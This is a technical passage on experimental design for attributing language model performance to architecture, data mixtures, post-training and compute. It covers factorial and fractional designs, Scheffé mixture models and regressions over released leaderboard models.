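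That test treats the 15 models as interchangeable apart from their recipes. But the models were also trained on different versions of the data, and three of the six reasoning-only models were a single configuration trained with different seeds. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos reshuffled labels only among models with the same version of the data, the p-value rose to 0.125. Only 16 arrangements were then possible, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0625.

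All 15 models also came from the same Qwen base model. The order of the two recipes reversed on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, where the reasoning-only recipe scored 62.5 and the two-phase recipe scored 68.1. With one run for each recipe, that reversal could be seed noise or an interaction between the recipe and the base model.

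## Designs that a training budget can pay for

Telling an interaction from seed noise takes many runs. A full factorial experiment trains at least one model for every combination of factor levels. Three architectures, four data mixtures and five post-training recipes make 60 combinations, or 180 runs with three seeds each. If every run included its own pretraining at the scale of SmolLM3, the experiment would take about 50 million GPU-hours. At the scale of Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter experiments, it would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of one SmolLM3 run.

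Training many models can take a lot of compute even when each one is small. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) crossed 25 data recipes with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours, as much as three SmolLM3 runs, even though the team stopped the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. The experiment varied only data, size and seed, and did not include post-training.

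A developer can save money by leaving out cells, training smaller models, or fine-tuning several models from each base model. Each approach is worthwhile only if an assumption about the effects is roughly true.

### What one-at-a-time tests cost

The cheapest way to leave out cells is the usual ablation, which changes one thing at a time. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, describes data ablations with 1.2-billion-parameter models. The team stopped training them at 150 billion tokens because finishing would have cost too much.

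Testing *k* on/off choices one at a time takes *k* + 1 runs. In the invented experiment on harmful answers, the baseline is a dense model with unfiltered data and helpfulness-only post-training, which answers 40% of harmful requests. Switching to a mixture of experts adds 8 points, filtering the data subtracts 20, and safety training subtracts 30. If these effects added, a model with all three changes would answer −2% of harmful requests, but it answers 6%.

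When results are noisy, one-at-a-time tests also need more runs than a full factorial to reach the same precision. In an eight-run factorial, every main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four, so its variance is half that of a single run. A one-at-a-time test compares one run with another, so its variance is twice that of a single run. To match the factorial's precision, the developer would have to train each of the four configurations four times. That would take 16 runs, twice as many as the full factorial, and the developer still could not estimate an interaction.

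### Running half of the cells

In a *fractional factorial* design, the developer trains models for only some of the cells, chosen to keep the comparisons balanced. In the invented experiment, a developer who can afford only four of the eight cells could mark a mixture of experts, unfiltered data and helpfulness-only post-training each as +, mark their alternatives as −, and train the four cells whose three signs multiply to +.

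| Architecture (A) | Data (D) | Post-training (P) | D × P | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 48 |
| + | − | − | + | 6 |
| − | + | − | − | 10 |
| − | − | + | − | 20 |

Each level of each factor occurs twice, and equally often with each level of every other factor. The two mixture-of-experts models average 27 and the two dense models average 15. Architecture therefore seems to make a difference of 12 points, but in the full experiment the difference was 3.75.

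The gap arises because the fourth column, data × post-training, has the same signs as the architecture column in these four cells, so any comparison of architectures also measures that interaction. In the full experiment the interaction effect was ±4.125, a difference of 8.25 points, which added to 3.75 gives the 12 points. Statisticians call two effects with identical columns *aliases*. Aliasing is a form of confounding that the experimenter accepts in advance to save runs.

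*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a simple way to find all the aliases. Let I stand for a column of plus signs. In this half, A × D × P is + in every cell, so I = ADP. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = DP, because any column multiplied by itself is I. Likewise, D = AP and P = AD. The half fraction therefore gives a data difference of 16 points (13.75 plus 2.25 from the AP interaction) and a post-training difference of 26 (24.75 plus 1.25 from the AD interaction). Both estimates are close to the true differences only because these interactions happen to be small.

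Training more seeds in the same four cells would not help, because the estimate would converge on 12 points. The developer has to run other cells. In the remaining four, which have rates of 40, 24, 12 and 5, I = −ADP, so the interaction is subtracted from the architecture effect. On its own, that half gives a difference of −4.5 points, which would suggest that a mixture of experts is safer. Running both halves lets the developer separate the two effects. The architecture effect is the average of 12 and −4.5, which is 3.75 points, and the interaction is half the difference between them, which is 8.25 points.

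### When interactions are small enough to ignore

Fractional designs rely on what NIST calls the sparsity of effects, the assumption that interactions, especially those among three or more factors, are small compared with the main effects they are mixed up with. The invented experiment has no interactions on a log scale, so on that scale the same four runs give all three main effects correctly. For example, the geometric mean of 48 and 6 is 1.2 times that of 10 and 20, and a factor of 1.2 is the true effect of a mixture of experts. A developer who expects effects to multiply should therefore take logarithms before leaving out cells.

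The sparsity assumption is doubtful where an effect might reverse, as with random rewards for Qwen and OLMo, or where factor levels are so extreme that some combinations fail outright. In the Arabic grid, interactions grew with model size. If that is typical, the assumption is also riskier for large models than for small ones.

A design's *resolution* measures how much it relies on sparsity. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* defines a design as having resolution R if no *n*-factor effect is aliased with an effect of fewer than R − *n* factors. The half fraction above has resolution III, because its main effects (*n* = 1) are aliased with two-factor interactions but not with each other. The table shows the smallest standard designs for ten on/off training choices.

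| Design | Runs | Effects it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 | Cannot estimate any interaction |
| Resolution III | 16 | Main effects from two-factor interactions |
| Resolution IV | 32 | Two-factor interactions from one another |
| Resolution V | 128 | Two-factor from three-factor interactions |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | None |

SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, recommends resolution V where the budget allows, and otherwise resolution IV with further runs if a group of aliased interactions turns out to matter. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of the parts of an AI coding tool, followed roughly this course. It covered 8 of 16 cells at resolution IV, then added the missing cell that the main effects predicted would be best. An extra run like this is worth doing in any fractional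 experiment, because it directly tests the combination the developer is about to adopt.

### Five changes in sixteen combinations

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a resolution V design to test five changes to language models with about 51 million active parameters: a mixture of experts, a newer optimiser (Muon), a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory, extra normalisation, and a gate on the attention output. A full factorial has 32 cells, and Sengupta trained 16, with two seeds each.

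On average, the mixture of experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. The five main effects account for about 96% of the variance between the 16 configurations, and the ten two-factor interactions for 4%. The mixture of experts accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, though some of that may come from size, since it tripled the total number of parameters.

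The second seed was important. With one run per cell, Sengupta had to estimate the standard deviation between runs from the spread of the effects themselves, using a method that assumes most of them are zero. That estimate was about 0.020, and only the three largest effects stood out. The repeated runs gave an estimate of 0.0036, which was small enough to confirm the benefit of normalisation and several interactions.

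When Sengupta added the gate alone to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019, so someone testing changes one at a time would have kept it. Over the 16 combinations, however, it raised the loss by 0.002 on average, which is within the noise. Two-factor interactions do not explain the discrepancy, because Sengupta's estimates together predict that the gate would change the baseline's loss by only about 0.001. That prediction is off by 0.02, roughly four times the standard error for such a comparison, so interactions among three or more changes probably played a part, although the design assumes they are negligible. But the baseline comparison used one seed, and Sengupta reports no others of its kind.

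### Why data mixtures need their own design

The proportions of a data mixture add up to one, so they can't be varied independently like the factors in a factorial experiment. If a mixture is 60% web text, 30% code and 10% scientific papers, raising code to 40% means cutting the other two by a total of 10 percentage points. The effect of code can therefore be defined only relative to the text it replaces.

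Chemists and food scientists have the same problem with recipes, and handle it with *mixture experiments*. NIST's *What is a mixture design?* lists the assumptions, including that the response depends only on the proportions, not on the total amount. This assumption is reasonable for models trained on equal amounts of fresh text. It fails when a source is so small that raising its proportion means repeating it.

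The usual model is a polynomial that the statistician Henry Scheffé introduced in 1958. For three sources with proportions x₁, x₂ and x₃, the second-order version is

E(y) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₂₃x₂x₃

The model has no separate constant, because adding 5 to every response is the same as adding 5 to β₁, β₂ and β₃. Each of these three coefficients is the expected response when one source is used alone, not an effect. If all three were equal and the other coefficients were zero, the mixture would make no difference. The effect of using source 1 alone instead of source 2 alone is β₁ − β₂.

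The coefficient β₁₂ measures how far a blend of sources 1 and 2 departs from the weighted average of the two. The departure is largest in an equal blend, where it is β₁₂/4. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* fits this model to the stretchiness of yarn made from three plastics. Polyethylene alone scores 11.7, polystyrene alone scores 9.4, and their β₁₂ is 19.0. An equal blend should therefore score 10.55 + 19.0/4 = 15.3, more than either plastic alone. When the response is a loss, lower is better, so a negative β₁₂ means the blend does better than the weighted average.

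### The RegMix runs as a mixture experiment

*RegMix* (2024) introduced a popular way of choosing data mixtures. The developer trains many small *proxy models*, which stand in for the large one, on random mixtures. The developer then fits a regression that predicts the result from the mixture's proportions, uses it to search a large set of simulated mixtures, and trains the large model on the one with the best prediction. The main experiment used 512 proxy models with 1 million parameters each, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 1 billion tokens from 17 sources.

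Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed these runs with Scheffé polynomials. The 17 sources give 17 first-order terms and 136 pairwise terms. Adding all the pairwise terms to the first-order model gave an F ratio of 6.5 with 136 and 359 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would produce. This implies that the pairwise terms removed about 71% of the residual sum of squares, or about 60% of the residual variance after allowing for the extra terms. Mao and Du then used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left 63 pairwise terms, 51 of them with negative coefficients.

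The four strongest interactions all involve Pile-CC, a collection of ordinary web pages. Its coefficient with arXiv papers is −2.62, so training on an equal blend of the two should give a loss 0.66 below the average from training on each separately. Scientific papers, court opinions and computer code look poor by their first-order coefficients but become useful alongside web text, so ranking the sources by main effects alone would undervalue them.

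The first-order coefficients are less reliable. The lowest, and therefore apparently the best, is for emails from the energy company Enron. The RegMix runs spread their tokens over many sources, so the coefficient for a model trained only on those emails is an extrapolation, and Mao and Du warn against treating it as an estimate of how such a model would perform.

Mao and Du also tested how well statistical models fitted to the small runs ranked new mixtures, including some used to train larger models. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. LightGBM is a machine-learning method based on decision trees, and the original RegMix work also used it.

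| Model fitted to the 512 runs | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Second-order Scheffé, weak terms removed | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| LightGBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Main effects alone get most of the ranking right, and adding interactions improves it at every model size. The second-order model's lead over LightGBM at 1 billion parameters is not reliable, because only 64 mixtures were available at that size and the confidence intervals overlap. The second-order model's advantage is that readers can see which pairs of sources matter.

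An *optimal design* chooses mixtures deliberately rather than at random, as RegMix did. Mao and Du searched for sets of mixtures that minimise the average variance of the model's predictions. Most proportions in the resulting designs are 0, one half or 1, because pure sources and equal blends of two give the most information about the coefficients. Random designs of the same size had about 13 times the average prediction variance.

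In simulations, about 350 well-chosen runs ranked mixtures as well as the original 512. Mao and Du describe the reduction as about 25%, although it is nearly a third. They trained no new models and generated the simulated results from their own fitted polynomial, so the model assumed by the design was exactly right. Real runs on a single source could easily give results that differ from the predictions of a polynomial fitted to broad mixtures, and some sources may not contain enough text for a full run.

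A simpler model could reduce the number of runs much further. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed the mixing method for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. For each benchmark task, they fitted the loss as a constant plus an exponential of a weighted sum of the source proportions. After subtracting the constant, the effects of the sources are additive on a log scale, so the model needs no separate term for each pair. They found that 3(*m* + 1) proxy runs were enough for *m* sources, which would be 54 runs for 17 sources. Their test used up to 24 topics from one web corpus, but sources as different as court opinions and computer code may interact in ways that this model cannot represent.

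### Small models as a design choice

Model size is also a factor, and a developer who experiments only on small models has fixed it at a single level. The developer can use small runs to choose the better of two data sets for a large run only if the difference between them has the same sign at both sizes. To predict how much better it will be, the developer also needs data and size not to interact at all on the scale of the response. The difference must also be larger than the variation between random seeds, and the small models must be capable enough for the test to detect it.

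In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 data recipes by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 80% of pairs, the recipe that was better at this size was also better at 1 billion parameters. This method is efficient, since the smaller models take roughly 2% of the compute, but it still picks the worse recipe in about 60 of the 300 pairs. Eight methods that fitted a curve through several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

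Some of those mistakes come from noise, not real reversals. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 points for some recipes. The choice of response variable also made a large difference. On two programming tests, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative. When the team measured the probability that the models assigned to correct solutions, small runs predicted about 80% of the pairs correctly.

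Mao and Du's second-order model ordered 94% of pairs correctly at 1 billion parameters, but this figure is not comparable with DataDecide's. Mao and Du measured loss, which is less noisy than accuracy, and their random mixtures probably differed more than many of the DataDecide recipes, some of which are variants of the same corpus. Candidates that are far apart are easier to rank, so a rank correlation, like η², depends on the levels in the experiment.

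Proxy models can also be too small. The Olmix team compared small models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.89 or higher for those with at least 15 million. RegMix's success with proxies described as having 1 million parameters seems consistent with this, because Chen and colleagues inspected its public code and found that the models had closer to 15 million.

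Changing the learning rate can change how data sets rank even when model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Because developers tune a large model's learning rate to suit its data, Wang and colleagues argue that each data set should be compared at its own best settings. When small models were trained at usual learning rates, their ranking of 23 data recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking at those best settings. With learning rates far below normal, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models they tried.

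Wang and colleagues explain this by analysing a single training step. The step changes the loss by the sum of two amounts. The first is proportional to the learning rate and depends on how similar the training and test data are. The second is proportional to the square of the learning rate and depends on the curvature of the loss. A tiny learning rate makes the second amount negligible and so removes much of the interaction between data and learning rate. The method is useful for ranking data sets, but it can't measure how large an effect will be at normal settings, because the model has barely trained.

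The largest models in these comparisons had about 1 billion parameters, and none had gone through post-training. The results give a developer some reason to trust small runs when choosing pretraining data, but no evidence that a filter's effect on harmful answers, or its interaction with safety training, will carry over to a much larger assistant.

### A layout for architecture, data and post-training

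A study of all three factors saves the most by reusing each base model for several post-training runs, because post-training costs much less than pretraining. Suppose a developer wants to compare two architectures, two data sets and two post-training recipes. It pretrains three base models with different seeds for each combination of architecture and data, which makes 12 base models. It then applies each recipe to every base model twice, with different seeds, which makes 48 finished models. If one post-training run costs 2% as much as pretraining, the whole experiment costs about as much as 13 pretraining runs. Pretraining a separate base model for each of the 48 would raise that to about 49.

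Every cell is filled, so no effects are aliased. But as in any split-plot design, the tests of architecture and data depend on the variation between base models, and 12 base models leave eight degrees of freedom for estimating it.

The table uses the variances from the earlier example, 0.74 for pretraining and 0.26 for post-training, so one unit is roughly the standard deviation between models in the same cell. It also assumes that the difference between the two recipes has a variance of 0.20 across base models. An interaction here is the change in one factor's effect between the two levels of another. The last column gives the effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level.

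| Effect | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Post-training × data, or post-training × architecture | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Data, or architecture | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| All three together | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Architecture × data | 1.04 | 3.3 |

The layout measures the effect of post-training well because each base model receives both recipes. It also shows fairly well whether a recipe works differently on filtered and unfiltered data. It measures the main effects of data and architecture less well, and would probably miss an interaction between them unless it was very large.

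More post-training runs would barely improve those weaker estimates. Doubling the number of finished models per base model lowers the standard error for data from 0.52 to 0.51, while doubling the number of pretraining seeds lowers it to 0.37. If the developer trained only one base model for each combination of architecture and data, it could test those two factors only by assuming that they don't interact, and the test would have only one degree of freedom for error.

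Post-training is cheap, so a design can include more post-training factors without raising the pretraining cost. With four on/off choices, such as whether to add safety demonstrations or a reward for refusing harmful requests, a resolution IV design needs eight finished models per base model, or 96 across the 12 base models.

At 290 GPU-hours each, the 12 pretraining runs would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, a little over 1% of the SmolLM3 run. A developer could therefore repeat the whole layout at a larger model size and test directly whether the effect of the data changes with scale.

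## Attribution from models already released

Many research groups can't afford even a small factorial experiment, but they can study models that other people have trained. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran until March 2025, published scores on the same benchmarks for more than 4,000 models. A researcher can combine such scores with what developers disclose about training and fit a regression:

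score = constant + coefficient₁ × feature₁ + coefficient₂ × feature₂ + … + error

An analysis of variance is a regression of this kind, with a feature for each factor level that equals 1 for models at that level and 0 for the rest. The arithmetic is the same for released models as for models trained in an experiment. But an experimenter picks combinations of levels that let each factor's effect be estimated separately, while released models have whatever combinations suited their developers.

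König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, compare this approach with observational studies in other sciences. Its main advantage is covering models far too large for most researchers to train. To read a coefficient as a causal effect, though, a researcher has to assume that the features vary separately, because the effects of two choices that always occur together can't be told apart. Developers' choices must also be unrelated to any unmeasured cause of the scores. König and colleagues call this condition exchangeability and point out that observational data alone can't test it. The errors must be independent too, as in any F test.

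### Factors that never vary separately

Model size and fine-tuning method vary together in a small study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) trained six models to write Bashkir. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, on three small GPT-2 models. For the other three, which had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, they used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, because full fine-tuning would not fit on the available processor.

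Arabov and Khaybullina then ran a separate one-way analysis of variance for each factor. For perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the tuning method accounted for 73% of the variance, the model for 54% and the seed for 13%. These shares add up to 140% because some of the same variation counts towards more than one factor. In a balanced factorial experiment, they could not total more than 100%.

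The overlap is easiest to see in another response variable, the proportion of generated tokens that were in Bashkir. Across nine results, the model accounted for 81% of the variance and the tuning method for 27%. Each model was tuned with only one method, so every difference between methods was also a difference between models, and the 27% is contained in the 81%. The perplexity shares can't come from the same layout, because the model's share would then be at least as large as the method's. The 15 perplexity results probably include extra runs in which the larger models had further pretraining on Bashkir. The seed is also confounded with the method, because the GPT-2 models, which were small and fully fine-tuned, had two seeds and the larger models had one.

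These shares also don't show which models did better. The GPT-2 models had lower, and so apparently better, perplexity than the larger models, but they split Bashkir words into more pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict. When Arabov and Khaybullina measured prediction per byte of text instead, the larger models were better. The method accounts for 73% of the variance in one measure and 72% in the other, although the two measures favour opposite groups. Arabov and Khaybullina acknowledge that model and method are confounded and say that separating them would require applying both methods to the same models.

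Released models often have this problem on a larger scale. If a company trains all its models on its own private data with its own post-training recipe, a regression can estimate one effect for the company, but not separate effects for its data and its recipe.

### Compute, date and developer in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, accept this limit and treat each major developer as a single factor level. They wanted to know how much of the difference between models comes from computing power, how much from techniques that spread across the industry, and how much from techniques that particular companies keep to themselves. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The response is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rescaled so that guessing earns zero. For a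 model with score *y* and training compute *C*, the regression is

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *C* + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of the score. Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a standard approximation. There are three release periods. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the rest are divided into three groups by the average compute of their models.

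The estimate of β is 0.789, which is the increase in log-odds from ten times as much compute, enough to take a model from 30% to 49% or from 80% to 90%. The equation has no terms for architecture, data or post-training. Anything a company does consistently goes into its developer effect, and anything that varies between its models goes into the residual ε, along with noise.

Together the three factors explain 52.6% of the variance in the log-odds, a proportion known as R². This proportion is harder to divide among the factors than in a balanced experiment because the factors are correlated. Newer models tend to use more compute, and some developers specialise in large models.

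Suppose compute alone explains 45% of the variance, release date alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute then adds 45 points if it enters the equation first and 20 if it enters second, while date adds 30 or 5. The Shapley method described earlier averages over the two orders, giving compute 32.5 points and date 17.5. Here it divides the overlap between correlated predictors instead of an interaction.

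Mertens and colleagues used this method to attribute about 32% of the variance to compute, 14% to developers and 7% to the release period. The other 47% was residual. When they kept only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the residual fell to 36%.

The Shapley split makes the shares add up, but it can give credit to a factor that has no effect. In the invented example, suppose date added nothing once compute was in the equation, so that the two together explained only 45%. Date would still receive 15 points, the average of 30 and 0, only because newer models use more compute.

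### A share of the variance and a share of a gain

Despite its 32%, compute appears to have mattered more than everything else put together in one comparison by Mertens and colleagues, between the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while compute rose by a factor of about 5,000, or 3.7 powers of ten. At 0.789 log-odds per power of ten, the increase in compute alone predicts a gain of 2.9, which is more than the actual gain.

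| | Share of variance across 809 models | Contribution to the gain (log-odds) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | +2.9 | 115% |
| Release period | 7% | +0.7 | 27% |
| Developer | 14% | +0.3 | 11% |
| Residual | 47% | −1.3 | −53% |

The variance share depends on how all 809 models differ, many of which have similar amounts of compute but very different scores, whereas the share of the gain depends on two models chosen because they held the record. Those two models' compute differs by a factor of 5,000, while the middle 90% of the sample spans a factor of 1,321. Contributions to a gain can also be negative, unlike these shares of the variance. Llama 2 70B scored higher than the regression predicts for its compute, date and developer, and GPT-4.5 scored lower, so the residual reduced the gain.

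Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Calculating these percentages requires a starting amount of compute above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ training operations. Starting from 10²² would give about 52% and 81%. The contributions in log-odds don't depend on this choice, so they are safer to quote.

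They do depend on the compute figures, and GPT-4.5's is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 with the same coefficients, and the residual would absorb the difference. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from that website. The last record holder was then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 to a gain of about 1.8, so it was still the largest factor. (The paper's appendix gives the total gain as 2.5, apparently left over from the comparison with GPT-4.5.)

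Percentage shares become meaningless when the total gain is small. The paper also compares the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. Between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, compute fell by a factor of 50 and the score rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%. The contributions were −1.4 for compute, +0.8 for the developer and +0.7 for the period. They sum to a gain of 0.1, so compute's share is about −1,400%.

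### Turning an effect into compute

An effect measured in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into a compute factor *M*, the multiple of compute that would improve the score equally. Multiplying compute by *M* raises the predicted log-odds by β log₁₀ *M*. Setting this equal to a period effect δ and solving for *M* gives

*M* = 10^(δ/β)

The effect of the last period relative to the first is 0.692, so *M* = 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. After adjusting for the developer, a model from the last period scored as well, on average, as a model from the first period with about 7.5 times the compute. *M* is analogous to the compute-equivalent gains that researchers estimate from ablations, but it is estimated from observational data.

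The same formula gives each developer's compute efficiency relative to the group of small developers. DeepSeek's factor is 2.3 and Microsoft's is about 60. OpenAI's is about 10, but its effect of 0.805 has a standard error of 0.692, so the data are not enough to conclude that OpenAI used compute more efficiently than small developers.

Because β is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in the slope can change the factor greatly. The paper reports separate regressions for several groups of models, and the coefficients imply very different factors for the same period.

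| Models | Compute slope β | Effect of last period δ | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Of these, 61 with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Of these, 61 with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The period effects in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slopes are estimated more precisely, with standard errors of 0.24 for the models with less compute and 0.12 for those with more. Ten times as much compute therefore seems to help smaller models more than twice as much as larger ones, even in log-odds. The main regression assumes one slope for every model, so it cannot capture this difference. If the slope of 0.467 applied all the way from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would contribute 1.7 to the gain instead of 2.9, or about two-thirds of it.

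Mertens and colleagues also tried replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend, and the logit with two alternatives, but the variance shares barely changed. When they gave each period its own slope, the estimates were 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80, which did not differ significantly. These checks make it unlikely that the importance of compute merely results from how the researchers divided time or transformed the scores. But they don't explain why the slope differs between smaller and larger models, so the factor of 7.5 is much less certain than the general finding that compute drives record scores.

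The results also depend on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the factor for the last period was 11 instead of 7.5. The gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and period, was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general dimension accounts for most of the differences in scores across 39 benchmarks. It calls the remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A regression on a single benchmark can't show whether a developer trains models more efficiently in general or its models are just good at that kind of test.

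The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, because the data don't include the amount. With them included, the variance shares didn't change, but progress in record scores depended less on training compute. Ten models out of more than 800 are too few to change the variance shares much. The data end in March 2025, so the percentages for the best models don't describe the systems that have held the record since.

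### What a release date stands for

Mertens and colleagues interpret the period effect as shared technical progress. But release date isn't a training choice, and its coefficient includes the effects of every unmeasured change over the same months. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a confounder because architectures and training data have changed over the years, and developers increasingly choose data that resembles benchmark tasks.

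In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested how much this change in data matters. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of the benchmarks during training, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data. They consider this acceptable, unlike training on the test questions themselves. They divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

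At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than the older ones. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task material, which gave the copies a similar lead over the originals. Training both the copies and the originals on more of the material removed that lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, showed no advantage for newer models until the team rewrote them as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. This suggests that the newer models had become better at this type of question, not that they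 had memorised the answers.

A close fit does not rule out confounding. The regressions in that study predicted scores from compute and date with an R² above 0.9, but the date effect probably did not reflect progress in architecture or algorithms.

The same could be true of the factor of 7.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended their analysis beyond MMLU and GSM8K to five other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. In the regression on 809 models, the period effect is 0.702 for models released from October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for later ones. The whole improvement therefore appears at about the time developers began to describe training on test tasks, with none afterwards. A change in pretraining data would explain this pattern more easily than steady technical progress. This pattern isn't strong evidence, because the corresponding effects among major developers are 0.15 and 0.31, with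 standard errors above 0.2.

Fine-tuning every model before comparing them is a useful compromise between observation and experiment. It took about 10,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of SmolLM3's main pretraining run. But as König and colleagues point out, fine-tuning changes the question from what a model learned in pretraining to how well it adapts to a task. If newer models had learned something valuable from their pretraining data, and older models learned the same thing from the fine-tuning, the difference would also vanish. The experiment supports the claim that task-related data produced the gap, but it doesn't show that the newer models' advantage was worthless to users.

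### Models with common ancestors

Many of the 809 models are also related to one another. Mertens and colleagues report that 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models, so at least 559 of the entries are modified versions of another model. The researchers gave each modified version the token count of its base model. Models that share a base therefore have almost the same compute in the data, and their errors are probably correlated, as in the nested experiments described earlier.

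If each base model had *m* entries and the errors of any two relatives had a correlation of ρ, then for judging a factor that relatives share, such as compute, *N* entries would be worth

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent models. Here *m* averages 3.65. With a correlation of 0.74, the value from the experiment on models of city locations, the 770 entries would be worth about 260. The true correlation is unknown, and families of unequal size would lower the number further.

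Mertens and colleagues partly allow for this by clustering their standard errors by developer, which lets the errors of one company's models be correlated. This may not account for correlations between related models from different companies, such as two firms' fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Clustering also leaves the coefficients and shares of variance unchanged, so a base model with 50 descendants still influences them far more than one that nobody fine-tuned.

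Shared ancestry also makes the other effects harder to interpret. When one company fine-tunes a base model in two ways during the same period, the regression has no factor that distinguishes the two versions, so their whole difference goes into the residual. Some of the residual 47% must come from post-training, but the regression can't separate it from the effects of training data and chance. And if the dataset lists a fine-tuned Llama model under the small company that released it, that company's effect includes the quality of Meta's pretraining.

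Even the amount of compute attributed to a model depends on whether researchers count the training of the models it was derived from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model that it had already trained. The 10^21.4 operations used in the comparison with Flan-UL2 are only enough to train a model of 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The 50-fold reduction in compute is partly due to this omission.

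A researcher can deal with much of this by giving every base model its own effect:

score = base-model effect + post-training effect + error

As in a split-plot design, researchers can measure the effect of post-training by comparing models with the same parent. To study compute, architecture or pretraining data, they still have to compare the 211 base models with one another.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, apply a related idea to more than 1,500 leaderboard models and six benchmarks. They treat the base model as a common confounder, because a strong base can raise several scores at once even if none of the abilities affects another. After controlling for the base model, they describe the results as a chain of three abilities, in which general problem-solving supports instruction-following,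 which supports mathematical reasoning. The direction of the chain depends on their assumptions, including that benchmark scores are linear combinations of a few hidden abilities. The chain describes relationships between abilities, so a developer can't use it to identify which training choice produced them.

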